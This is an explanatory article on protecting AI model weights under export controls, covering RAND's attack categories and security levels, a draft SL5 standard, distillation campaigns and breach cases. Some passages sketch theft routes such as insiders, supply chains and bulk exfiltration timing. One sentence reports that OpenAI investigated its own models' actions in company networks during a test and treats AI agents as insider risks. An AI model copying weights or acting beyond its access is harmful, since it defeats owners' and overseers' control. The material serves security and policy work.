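# Model-weight security as a condition of AI chip and model exports

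## Model weights, export licences and two kinds of condition

Model-weight security is the protection of a trained AI model's weights, its numerical parameters, from theft and copying. A state whose companies sell advanced AI chips abroad, or store their models there, can make this protection a condition of the trade. A foreign buyer then gets the chips only if it agrees to meet a stated standard for guarding the weights that those chips will hold or produce. The reasoning is the same as for ordinary export controls. A government that refuses to ship chips or models to a rival gains little if the rival can steal a finished model from a data center in a third country. But a security standard also determines much about how the data center runs, including who may enter the server hall and which software the machines use, and governments do not normally decide such things for companies in other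 countries.

Much of the law on this question is in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them.

### What one copy is worth

A large AI model is a very long calculation. It turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed order, and turns the result into new text. The order is the model's architecture, and the multipliers are its weights. A toy model with inputs 2 and 3 might multiply the 2 by a weight of 0.5 and the 3 by a weight of −1, then add the products to get −2. If the right answer was 0, training would shift both weights slightly to bring the sum closer to 0, then do the same with the next example. A frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, is trained this way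 on enormous amounts of data and ends up as a file that can take up terabytes.

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule on chip and model exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained why a model's weights matter more than its architecture. Without trained weights, a model produces mostly meaningless output. Basic architectures and their supporting code are often public, and where they are not, reverse engineering them may be much easier than training new weights.

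RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organization, made the same point by comparing costs. A model's weights combine its expensive inputs: computing power, training data and improvements to the training method. The reported training cost was $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone rebuilding such a model from scratch would need all the same inputs. Someone with a copy of the weights needs only the architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power for inference (running the finished model). RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, a thief could generate about 15 trillion tokens before the running costs matched GPT-4's reported training cost. Both figures are early estimates and will have changed since, but hardly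 by enough to make copying a model more expensive than training one.

A developer that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests or close accounts, but it has no such control over a copy on somebody else's machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent almost half his working time thinking about "protecting that one file".

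A thief who steals the weights file does not get the training data, the training code or the people who could build the next version, and the file loses value as better models appear. BIS thought the risk of theft might be greatest for the largest and most advanced models at any given time.

To run a model, the holder of its weights has to load them into the memory of suitable chips. A file of several terabytes needs many chips working together, and serving millions of users takes far more. Limits on chip exports therefore make stolen weights somewhat less useful, since a country short of chips can run a stolen model only for a limited number of people and tasks. The shortage would badly hamper a company that wants to sell a chatbot to the public, but it would matter much less to an intelligence service with a few valuable jobs in mind. BIS based its earlier chip controls on the judgment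 that foreign military and intelligence services could make use of even small quantities of advanced chips.

Export-control officials use the word diversion for the transfer of a controlled item to a user or country that the exporting state has barred. People usually picture a crate of chips that goes to a front company and then over a border. Model weights can be diverted without a physical shipment, which is called intangible diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that weights taken out of a data center can be copied and sent anywhere in the world at once. The owner still has the original and may notice nothing missing.

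This applies only to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights secret. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so guarding one particular copy has no value, as RAND observed. BIS did not require a licence to export published weights even when it controlled others.

### One company, three sites

In a hypothetical case, a data-center company operates in a country outside the United States that can receive advanced US chips only under licence. The company runs three sites, all on US chips. Site A hosts the closed model of a US laboratory that wants its model close to customers in the region. The company rents Sites B and C to the country's national laboratory, which trains a model there and keeps the weights secret.

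The weights at Site A belong to the US laboratory. Americans trained them, and the weights were then moved across a border to the site. The laboratory and the US government want much the same thing, and the laboratory could write strict security terms into its hosting contract even if no law required them.

At Sites B and C, the weights belong to the national laboratory. They were created on site, not exported, and the United States supplied the chips. The laboratory has its own reasons to prevent theft, but it answers to a different government and may judge the risk differently from Washington.

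A recipient is any foreign company or body that receives controlled chips or weights. It is a host if it stores weights that somebody else trained, and a developer if it trains its own weights on exported chips. The company is the host at Site A, and the national laboratory is the developer at Sites B and C, though it rents its chips. The company owns the machines at those two sites, employs the technicians and may keep the laboratory's files on its disks, so a thief could get in through either organization.

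### What a licence permits

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction. Under the EAR, whether an exporter needs one depends on the item's classification, its destination, who will use it and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the regulations on licensing, limits the permission to the items, end uses and parties described in the application. For Site B, a US chip maker would apply, naming the data-center company as the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and the national laboratory as the end user.

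A licence exception lets an exporter proceed without applying for a licence if the transaction meets every term of the exception. Those terms can be demanding, as in BIS's 2025 framework, which included exceptions that required compliance with security measures.

A licence condition is a term that narrows what the licence permits. BIS may ask an applicant to accept conditions while the application is under review. If BIS is about to refuse, it may instead negotiate changes and seek the agreement of the foreign parties. The applicant then has to tell the consignee and the end user which conditions apply to them. In the invented case, this is how a duty set by BIS would reach a national laboratory that has never written to the agency.

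An end-use control requires a licence because of what someone will do with an item, even if the destination alone would not require one. Since November 2026, for example, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of remote computing power, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

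Re-export is the shipment or transmission of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. The data-center company would re-export chips if it moved servers from Site C to a branch across the border. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Reexport*, also covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a national of a third country, which can happen within a single room. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, a US-made item remains subject to the EAR however many times it is resold or transferred.

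Since 2016, the regulation has defined an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country (CustomsMobile, *Transfer (in-country)*). The BIS guidance, last updated in 2015, describes a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another. The difference matters for data centers because, under the regulation, a transfer can happen without the chips moving. If the company leaves the chips at Site C in their racks but turns them to a use that requires a licence, it has made a transfer. BIS applied that reading in its November 2026 rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the duty to get a licence can fall on an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

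BIS created a separate control category for the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025. It announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the category in November 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). With the category gone, the chip licence becomes the natural place to attach a duty to protect weights at all three sites.

### Diversion conditions and conduct conditions

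A diversion condition keeps a controlled item from barred users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to include several standard ones in its licences, such as a ban on re-export without US permission and a limit to the stated end use and end users. It dropped them from general use in December 2014 because the regulations already imposed the same limits, according to its *Can you provide some examples of conditions that were included on licenses*.

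Such conditions can require substantial work. Under a January 2026 policy on certain AI chips for China and Macau, the importer has to vet its own customers and stop prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). These US requirements affect how the importer sells, but they all still serve to control who can use the chips.

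A conduct condition governs how the recipient develops, deploys or runs AI, beyond keeping the item from barred users. An exporting state might require the national laboratory to check before release whether its model could help people make or use weapons, cap the size of its training runs, or forbid it from using the model to monitor the country's own citizens. These conditions would bind the laboratory even if no barred user ever gained access to the chips.

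The two types are best understood as the ends of a scale. Another old standard condition, "no military end use", already fell somewhere in the middle. It restricted what an approved buyer could do with its purchase, but its aim was the familiar one of keeping a civilian item out of military work.

A weight-security condition, which requires the recipient to protect weights to a stated standard, is harder to classify. Like a diversion condition, it is meant to stop a barred country from obtaining something, and the theft of weights from Site A would give that country a US model as surely as a smuggled copy would. But a recipient can obey most diversion conditions by not reselling, not re-exporting and not serving the wrong customer. Under a weight-security condition, the recipient is a possible victim of theft and has to build and staff defences, perhaps against the intelligence service of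 a large state. That means changing its network, buildings and hiring, so to the company the condition looks much like a conduct condition. The 2025 framework combined the two concerns, since BIS wanted models and chip clusters abroad safe from "diversion or misuse".

Theft at sites B and C is also harder to call diversion, because the thief would take model weights, which the United States did not export. The argument for calling it diversion anyway is that the weights contain the results of the chips' computation, so a barred country that copies them has, in effect, used hardware that the export controls were meant to deny it. The obvious objection is that the same argument would cover a drug formula or a bridge design worked out on those chips. A state that exports machine tools does not usually claim a say in how the buyer secures what it makes with them.

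The best reply is that a stolen drug formula gives the thief one drug, whereas stolen weights give a system that the thief can set to new tasks for as long as it has chips to run it. That reply is strong for a general model that can find flaws in other people's software and weak for one that only forecasts rainfall, so the case for extending the licence conditions to Sites B and C depends on what the national laboratory is training there.

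## How weights can be stolen, and what securing them leaves open

Whether a weight-security condition justifies its cost to a foreign company depends partly on how easily someone could steal the weights without it, and partly on how much of the model's value barred users could still get in ways that securing the weights would not prevent.

### RAND's nine categories of attack

In its 2024 report, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone reach and copy model weights, in nine categories. The researchers drew on published work and interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. They included a method if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if several experts vouched for cases that were never made public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

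The table gives the categories and the number of methods in each. The last column, which is not RAND's, applies the categories to Site A, the hypothetical data center abroad that hosts a US laboratory's closed model.

| RAND's category | Methods | What it covers | Effect of a foreign site and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software | Small |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Stealing or guessing passwords and keys, then widening the access they give | Small, though the operator's staff hold credentials too |
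| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption or software that decides who gets in | Depends on who supplies the system |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Faulty settings, extra copies, less secure side entrances | Larger, since Site A's copy is itself an extra copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; rebuilding a model from its answers | Small |
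| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping; reaching machines that have no internet connection | Larger |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Anything from evading a door control to a military takeover | Much larger |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Getting in through suppliers of equipment, code or services | Larger, since the operator is now a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planting an employee, pressure on the organization | Much larger |

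Intruders can exploit software flaws or use stolen passwords from another continent, so a data center's location makes little difference to those attacks. Location matters when thieves have to get close to the machines or the people who run them. An armed break-in, for example, seems far-fetched at a data center in Virginia but less so at one in a country with a hostile neighbour.

The host government is also a concern. RAND's researchers mostly assumed a foreign state that has to work in secret, and they warned that organizations would have "a significantly harder time" protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services run operations on their own soil. Such a service could pressure the operator's management, place its own people on the staff or use a warrant to demand access. The US laboratory can vet its employees at home but would struggle to vet the operator's technicians.

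At Sites B and C, by contrast, the weights belong to the host country's own national laboratory, so the host government has little reason to steal them. Washington would worry more about another state's intelligence service getting in, or about the laboratory deliberately giving the weights to a barred country. A security standard would not prevent such a transfer, so the exporting state would have to forbid it separately.

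Insiders can still steal weights, or help others steal them, when the machines stay at home. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed that insiders were a significant risk. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (The Indian Express) reports that US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, in October 2026, and that the Justice Department charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge remains an allegation, and it concerns eavesdropping, not weights. Companies now also have to treat AI agents inside their networks as an insider risk, since OpenAI (2026) has had to investigate what its own models did in its network and that of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, during a test in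 July.

RAND also asked its experts to score how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The scores are for a victim with only ordinary commercial security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. Eight of the 38 methods were rated infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

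The experts in RAND's assessment mostly agreed about digital intrusion, but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and about what the strongest attackers can do. A foreign site makes physical, supply-chain and human-intelligence attacks easier, so the claim that weights are less safe abroad rests on the part of the assessment where expert opinion was most divided. The disagreement is about how much the risk grows, though, and hardly anyone would argue that a hostile host government lowers it.

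### Copying a file and smuggling a chip

RAND considered a frontier model's size an advantage for defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a theft of passwords. How much this helps depends on the speed of the connection. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the time to send one copy.

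| Speed of the outgoing link | Time to send 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | about 37 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | about 62 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | about 259 days |

At the highest of these speeds, a thief could copy the weights out during a lunch break. At the lowest, the thief would have to go unnoticed for more than eight months, so limits on outgoing traffic are among the technical checks an exporting state could ask for. These times are best read as upper limits because weights compress well. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to this kind of theft.

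A slow theft also yields an older model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. If that gap held, a thief in China who started copying a model on the day of its release and needed 259 days would finish after Chinese developers had caught up with it, while a thief who needed 37 minutes would gain the whole lead.

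Network limits do not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the server hall, and 2.8 terabytes fits on a single drive. At Site A, the operator's control of doors and staff is therefore as important as its control of the network.

Smuggling chips is slower than stealing weights and leaves more traces. A smuggler who wants 10,000 advanced chips in a barred country has to buy, pack and move them all, and each shipment gives a customs officer or a supplier another chance to notice. An inspector can later visit the original buyer and check the number of chips in the racks against the licence. A similar inspection would not reveal a theft of weights, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays in place.

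If exported chips go missing, the exporting state can limit the loss by refusing further shipments. It has no comparable remedy for stolen weights, because a copied file cannot be recalled and the first theft can take the entire model. A condition on chips can therefore rely partly on checks after delivery, but a condition on weights has to prevent the theft.

### The public record

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by independent experts from many countries, found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in 2024. In both cases the copy seems to have come from someone with permission to use the model, not from an intruder, so the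 two findings are compatible.

The closest public case since then involves a model host, Fireworks AI, a California company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Later that month, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that housed some of the company's development machines and reached those machines through it.

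On November 9, Fireworks AI said that the early October breach had affected the "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" of a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Chinese-language *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) described the models as unfinished weights.

These were customers' half-trained models, very different from the closed weights of a frontier laboratory, and access to a file does not prove that the intruders kept a copy. But the second break-in illustrates the risk at the hypothetical Site A. The customers had entrusted their data to Fireworks, which had put some of its machines with another company, and the attackers came in through that company. The data-center operator at Site A is in the same position as the cloud provider.

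A host that must report thefts to an exporting government may not know for weeks that one has occurred. On November 7, Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported, based on an earlier Fireworks bulletin, that the company had found no evidence of access to models. That finding changed two days later, about a month after Fireworks had discovered the break-in.

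Most of the criminals in this wave of attacks seem not to have been after weights. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae. In several incidents, the intruders looked for access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and then ran the model at the victim's expense. Intruders used one stolen key to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. Greig reported that investigators at Google had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

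Stealing an access key instead of the weights makes sense for a criminal, who can then run the model on somebody else's chips. An intelligence service would have good reason to prefer the weights, since the model's owner can cancel a key and see what the thief is asking. What criminals steal is therefore weak evidence of what states intend to steal.

The lack of confirmed state thefts of frontier models is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the great majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. A successful thief also has no reason to announce the theft. Governments that set security conditions on exports have to decide under this uncertainty, though they may have classified evidence that outsiders cannot assess.

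### Know-how

The methods for making the next model are mostly in code, documents and people's heads rather than in the weights file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by a later RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls these methods algorithmic insights and defines them as new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term covers ways of training a model, improving it after the main training run and running it more cheaply. The paper identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five insight security levels, matched to the five classes of attacker in the 2024 report.

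Twenty experts consulted in and around a May 2025 workshop rated human and organizational routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. An engineer can give away an important idea in a conversation at a party or in a conference talk. Some of the most valuable ideas are also among the shortest, so size doesn't protect know-how the way it protects weights.

A country cut off from chips would want its rivals' know-how because better methods can offset a shortage of chips during training, the stage at which stolen weights of an existing model help least. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a reduction of about 2.8 times a year, which the RAND team rounds to three. On that average, a developer that obtained a year's worth of its rivals' methods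 could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the chips.

The team's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models matched leading US systems on several benchmarks with reportedly far less computing power, at least partly because of better methods. This shows how valuable methods can be, though DeepSeek may not have stolen them and the size of the saving is disputed. The $5.6 million DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run, and analysts have estimated its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

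Stolen weights are sometimes more useful to a thief than stolen know-how, because weights work as soon as they are loaded, while a training method is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to apply it. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a buyer could pass a stolen method on to a better-equipped developer.

A laboratory must also do more to protect know-how than to protect weights. The RAND team's main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people know all of it. At the higher security levels, the team adds isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

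The operator of Site A does not need to know how the US laboratory trained its model, so the laboratory can keep most of its methods at home, although the weights may reveal some of them. At Sites B and C, the researchers, methods and weights all belong to the national laboratory. Under a chip licence that protected know-how there, the United States would decide which of another country's scientists may discuss their work and with whom, which is a conduct condition in almost any sense of the term.

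The United States would also be asking for more than some of its own companies have managed. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and one person said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work in August. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *AI #192* that testers looking for weaknesses at Anthropic got into the company's internal messaging system through flaws in outside suppliers' products. Neither account shows that know-how reached a foreign state, but a foreign laboratory could reasonably cite both in a negotiation.

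### Imitation through a model's answers

A rival can learn a good deal from a model without breaking into any network. In distillation, a developer asks somebody else's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. RAND's 2024 list includes distillation among the AI-specific attacks, but the weights never leave their owner's machines, so a standard that governs access to the file would not prevent it.

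In September 2026, in the latest case with official backing, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency stated that six AI firms based in China had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports the same warning, so it isn't independent evidence, and readers have to trust the agencies' attribution. The campaigns have probably moved on to newer models since, as thezvi's *AI #193* in November named GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, as the new favourite target.

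If rivals can learn from a model's answers, a government might wonder why it should spend so much diplomatic effort on protecting the weights. One reason is that a thief with the weights has the original model, while an imitator has to train a different one on its own chips and can learn only what the answers reveal. The gap of about six and a half months that 80,000 Hours describes has persisted despite these campaigns, which suggests that imitation does not transfer everything, though a shortage of chips also helps explain the gap.

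Whoever controls the accounts has to defend against distillation, through identity checks and limits on suspicious use. A foreign host, such as the operator of Site A, could also collect the model's answers in bulk if it can read the traffic between the model and its customers, and so could anyone who breaks into its records. A security standard that covers only the weights file would not protect those records. Neither would the customer checks that some chip licences already require, because they apply to the service's users, not to the company that runs it.

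### Weights that the owner publishes

Most of China's leading developers, which are among the companies the United States most wants to restrain, publish their best models, according to 80,000 Hours. If they keep doing so and stay about half a year behind, protecting a closed US model from theft preserves a lead of only about six months. That could still matter a great deal for a model that can find flaws in other people's software, because defenders could use the time to repair them.

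Publication is a particular problem at Sites B and C. The national laboratory could meet every security requirement and then post its weights online without breaking a rule that covers only theft. An exporting state could prevent this only by forbidding publication outright. It would then be telling another country's laboratory what it may do with its own model, even though the laboratory had met every security requirement.

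## The proposed security levels

A requirement to keep model weights secure means little until the exporting state specifies which attackers the recipient must be able to stop. Ordinary good security practice can stop an amateur, but stopping a large state's intelligence service, if anyone can, would require changing how almost every part of a data center works. RAND's 2024 report set out a scale of security levels that reflects this difference, and much of the later work on weight security uses its terms.

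### Five classes of attack

RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, according to the money, skill, staff, existing access and equipment behind them:

- OC1 covers amateurs, meaning hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones who attack whatever they can reach without choosing a target.
- OC2 covers professional but opportunistic work, such as a skilled individual making a moderate effort or a capable group attacking a low-priority target.
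- OC3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies. The most capable states can mount more than 100 of these a year.
- OC5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

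The classes describe operations, so the same group can fall into more than one class. A criminal group that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies is mounting an OC2 operation. If it spends months on one laboratory, that operation is OC3. An intelligence agency's operation moves from OC4 to OC5 when its government makes the target a top priority.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes OC5 as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and using access that their state has built up over decades.

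RAND warned against judging security by the price of breaking in, which can make an attack look too expensive to be likely. It reasoned that a state reuses its tools and hidden access, so each further attack costs far less than the first. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a Washington Post report that RAND cites.

### What each level requires

RAND matched a security level, SL1 to SL5, to each class of attack. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" attacks of the matching class. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart them. The measures in the table are a small sample from RAND's lists.

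| Level | Attacks it should stop | Representative measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Multifactor authentication; a log of who opens sensitive files; commercial network-security products; basic staff training |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | Weights on servers only, never on personal machines; encryption keys in a dedicated system; guarded data centers with a visitor log; outside security reviews |
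| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Few, centrally managed copies of the weights; access only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat program; mock attacks by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of weights even while in use; no personal devices near the machines; vetting of investors |
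| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks; supervision of everyone who enters; hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

RAND's researchers first listed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it blocks. Multifactor authentication belongs at SL1 because even amateurs can guess passwords. Protection against devices that pick up a computer's stray electromagnetic signals starts at SL4, where the attackers are state agencies. The researchers then adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation, so the levels also reflect expert judgement about how measures work together.

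Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and many measures become stricter at each level. For example, SL2 requires guards and a visitor log, SL3 adds sweeps of the building for intruders and hidden devices, and SL5 prohibits unsupervised entry.

The number of independent security layers, meaning defences that an attacker has to defeat one by one, rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one-in-three chance of defeating any single layer, the chance of defeating them all would be one in nine with two layers, one in 81 with four and one in 6,561 with eight. But eight layers protect no better than one if a single administrator's password opens them all.

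Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one way in. If the operator of the hypothetical Site A secured its network to SL4 but its doors only to SL2, the weights would have only SL2 protection. RAND's list for SL2 also omits insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A US laboratory worried about the operator's technicians would therefore need at least SL3.

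RAND's five settings for protecting a model include one like Site A, in which a separate organization runs the model independently. But the report covers measures that AI organizations can take themselves, and at Site A the operator would be responsible for many of those measures.

### Effort, disagreement and missing products

RAND described the effort mostly in relative terms. An organization gets much of SL1 by using a modern cloud provider. SL2 consists mainly of applying good industry practice everywhere. SL3 requires an organization to sharply reduce the number of ways into its systems, and SL4 goes far enough to reduce productivity and convenience. Some of the work at the highest levels may take years. RAND advised organizations to master one level before investing in the next, but said those that need to climb several levels quickly should instead start early on the slowest items.

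The experts who advised RAND largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also believed that weights could be secure only if a few dozen staff or fewer had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

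They also argued over limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, because these limits restrict how many people a model can serve. If a token takes about four bytes, the 1-megabit-per-second link, over which a thief would need 259 days to copy the weights, can carry about 31,000 tokens a second. That is enough for about 600 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. A link ten times as fast could serve about 6,000 people, but would cut the copying time to 26 days. Either limit could work for a research group or a ministry, but not for a company with millions of customers.

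Several products that the upper levels rely on did not exist or were not ready in 2024. RAND's experts agreed strongly on the value of confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read, but RAND judged it "nascent and not production-ready" in mid-2024. RAND also wanted a device that would hold weights the way banks' security modules hold encryption keys, letting users run the model without reading the file. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still treats such devices, which it calls secure weight modules, as a proposal.

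Confidential computing has made more progress. In a report with the security firm Pattern Labs, Anthropic described a way to run a model so that only servers that prove they are trustworthy can read the data. Anthropic presented the method as part of its effort to protect weights from the attackers in RAND's report.

The chips themselves still fall short of SL5, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, so a thief who takes over that processor may be able to weaken the protection. Commercial designs also don't account for physical attacks. This matters most at a place like Site A, because another company's employees have physical access to the chips.

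Another gap is that an attacker who controls the computer might combine several approved operations, each harmless on its own, to leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defences. The chip could refuse to run tasks outside an approved sequence, or the organization could merge its operations into a few large programs and check that these cannot leak data alone or in combination.

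### A scale for security teams, not a regulation

RAND wrote that its lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It meant them to inform security teams' decisions, with each organization adapting them to its own circumstances. RAND warned that detailed rules can draw an organization's attention away from its real weaknesses and towards a checklist. It also pointed out that the levels do not determine how much security a given model needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise called their framework of levels for know-how "conditional rather than prescriptive".

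RAND wanted governments to use the scale as a common language. A company's security team may protect the company's interests without adequately protecting the public's, so RAND thought policymakers should be able to question the team's choices, whether through regulation or voluntary commitments.

A licence that said only "meet SL3" would be ambiguous, because SL3 has both a definition (the system can likely stop OC3 attacks) and a list of measures. A recipient might complete the list and still be open to a clever insider, or stop every insider with different measures. A licensing officer would have to say whether the definition or the list counts. Above SL3, the officer would also be choosing among experts who disagree about what the level requires. Choosing a level for a particular export raises further questions about the model and the destination.

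### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a nonprofit effort, founded in March 2025, that brings together staff of frontier laboratories, government security specialists, chip providers and data-center operators. The draft adds instructions to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and covers 43 of those controls in ten groups.

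The draft covers only work that has to start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff programs. It leaves many other controls that SL5 needs to later versions, so a site could meet all 43 controls in the draft and still fall short of SL5. Besides weights, the draft also covers research, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out. Each organization decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection.

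Under the draft, all work takes place on a network with no outside connection. Within it, the machines that handle weights directly are in smaller zones called weight enclaves. Only tested and signed code may run there, and researchers may not run commands interactively, as they ordinarily would. Experiments that do not need the weights run elsewhere on the isolated network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. The draft does not specify the speed limit, which depends on the size of the model.

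Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and any larger transfer between enclaves has to travel on encrypted disks. If the national laboratory wanted to train a single model across Sites B and C, it would probably have to change its methods or give up the idea. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about training in which the sites exchange updates by disk once a day.

The draft's building requirements adapt the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The rooms have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person. Shielded cabinets around the machines must weaken stray signals by 100 decibels, which cuts the signals' power by a factor of ten billion.

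The draft replaces government security clearances with five sensitivity levels for staff, from ordinary employees to the few custodians of the weights. Candidates fill in a private version of the US government's background form, and those for the top two levels also go through interviews. The organization rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only custodians may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

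The chips need features such as memory that the rest of the computer cannot read, encrypted links between chips and protection against tampering. Manufacturers have to design these features in before they finalize the silicon, so a data center that buys its chips before adopting the standard may be unable to comply.

Thiergart and colleagues list several doubts about their own draft. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against the most capable states without government help. They also do not know how to screen non-US citizens and staff at foreign offices as rigorously, which would be a central question if the standard were used abroad. The draft requires organizations to check incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, although nobody yet has a reliable way to do so. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and the drafters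 ask how much assurance that gives.

Some of the best tools are available only to the US government and its contractors, including encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency and a program of trusted chip factories. A foreign data-center company would find them even harder to obtain.

The draft would be a poor fit for Site A, which serves a laboratory's customers and so needs a connection to them. It covers training, research and an organization's own use of its models, and it bars anything the public can reach from the isolated network. The national laboratory at Sites B and C is closer to the intended user, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as a laboratory close to automating its own AI research.

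The drafters aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could switch to it within six months of deciding to. But on its undated project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force thought that by default SL5 would probably arrive only after AI systems had begun to automate AI research, which is when the drafters expect states to want the weights most.

### RAND's data center for running models

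RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) addresses a narrower problem. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models but do not train them. The plan relies on strict partitioning, which divides the system into separate parts so that a break-in to one does not open the others.

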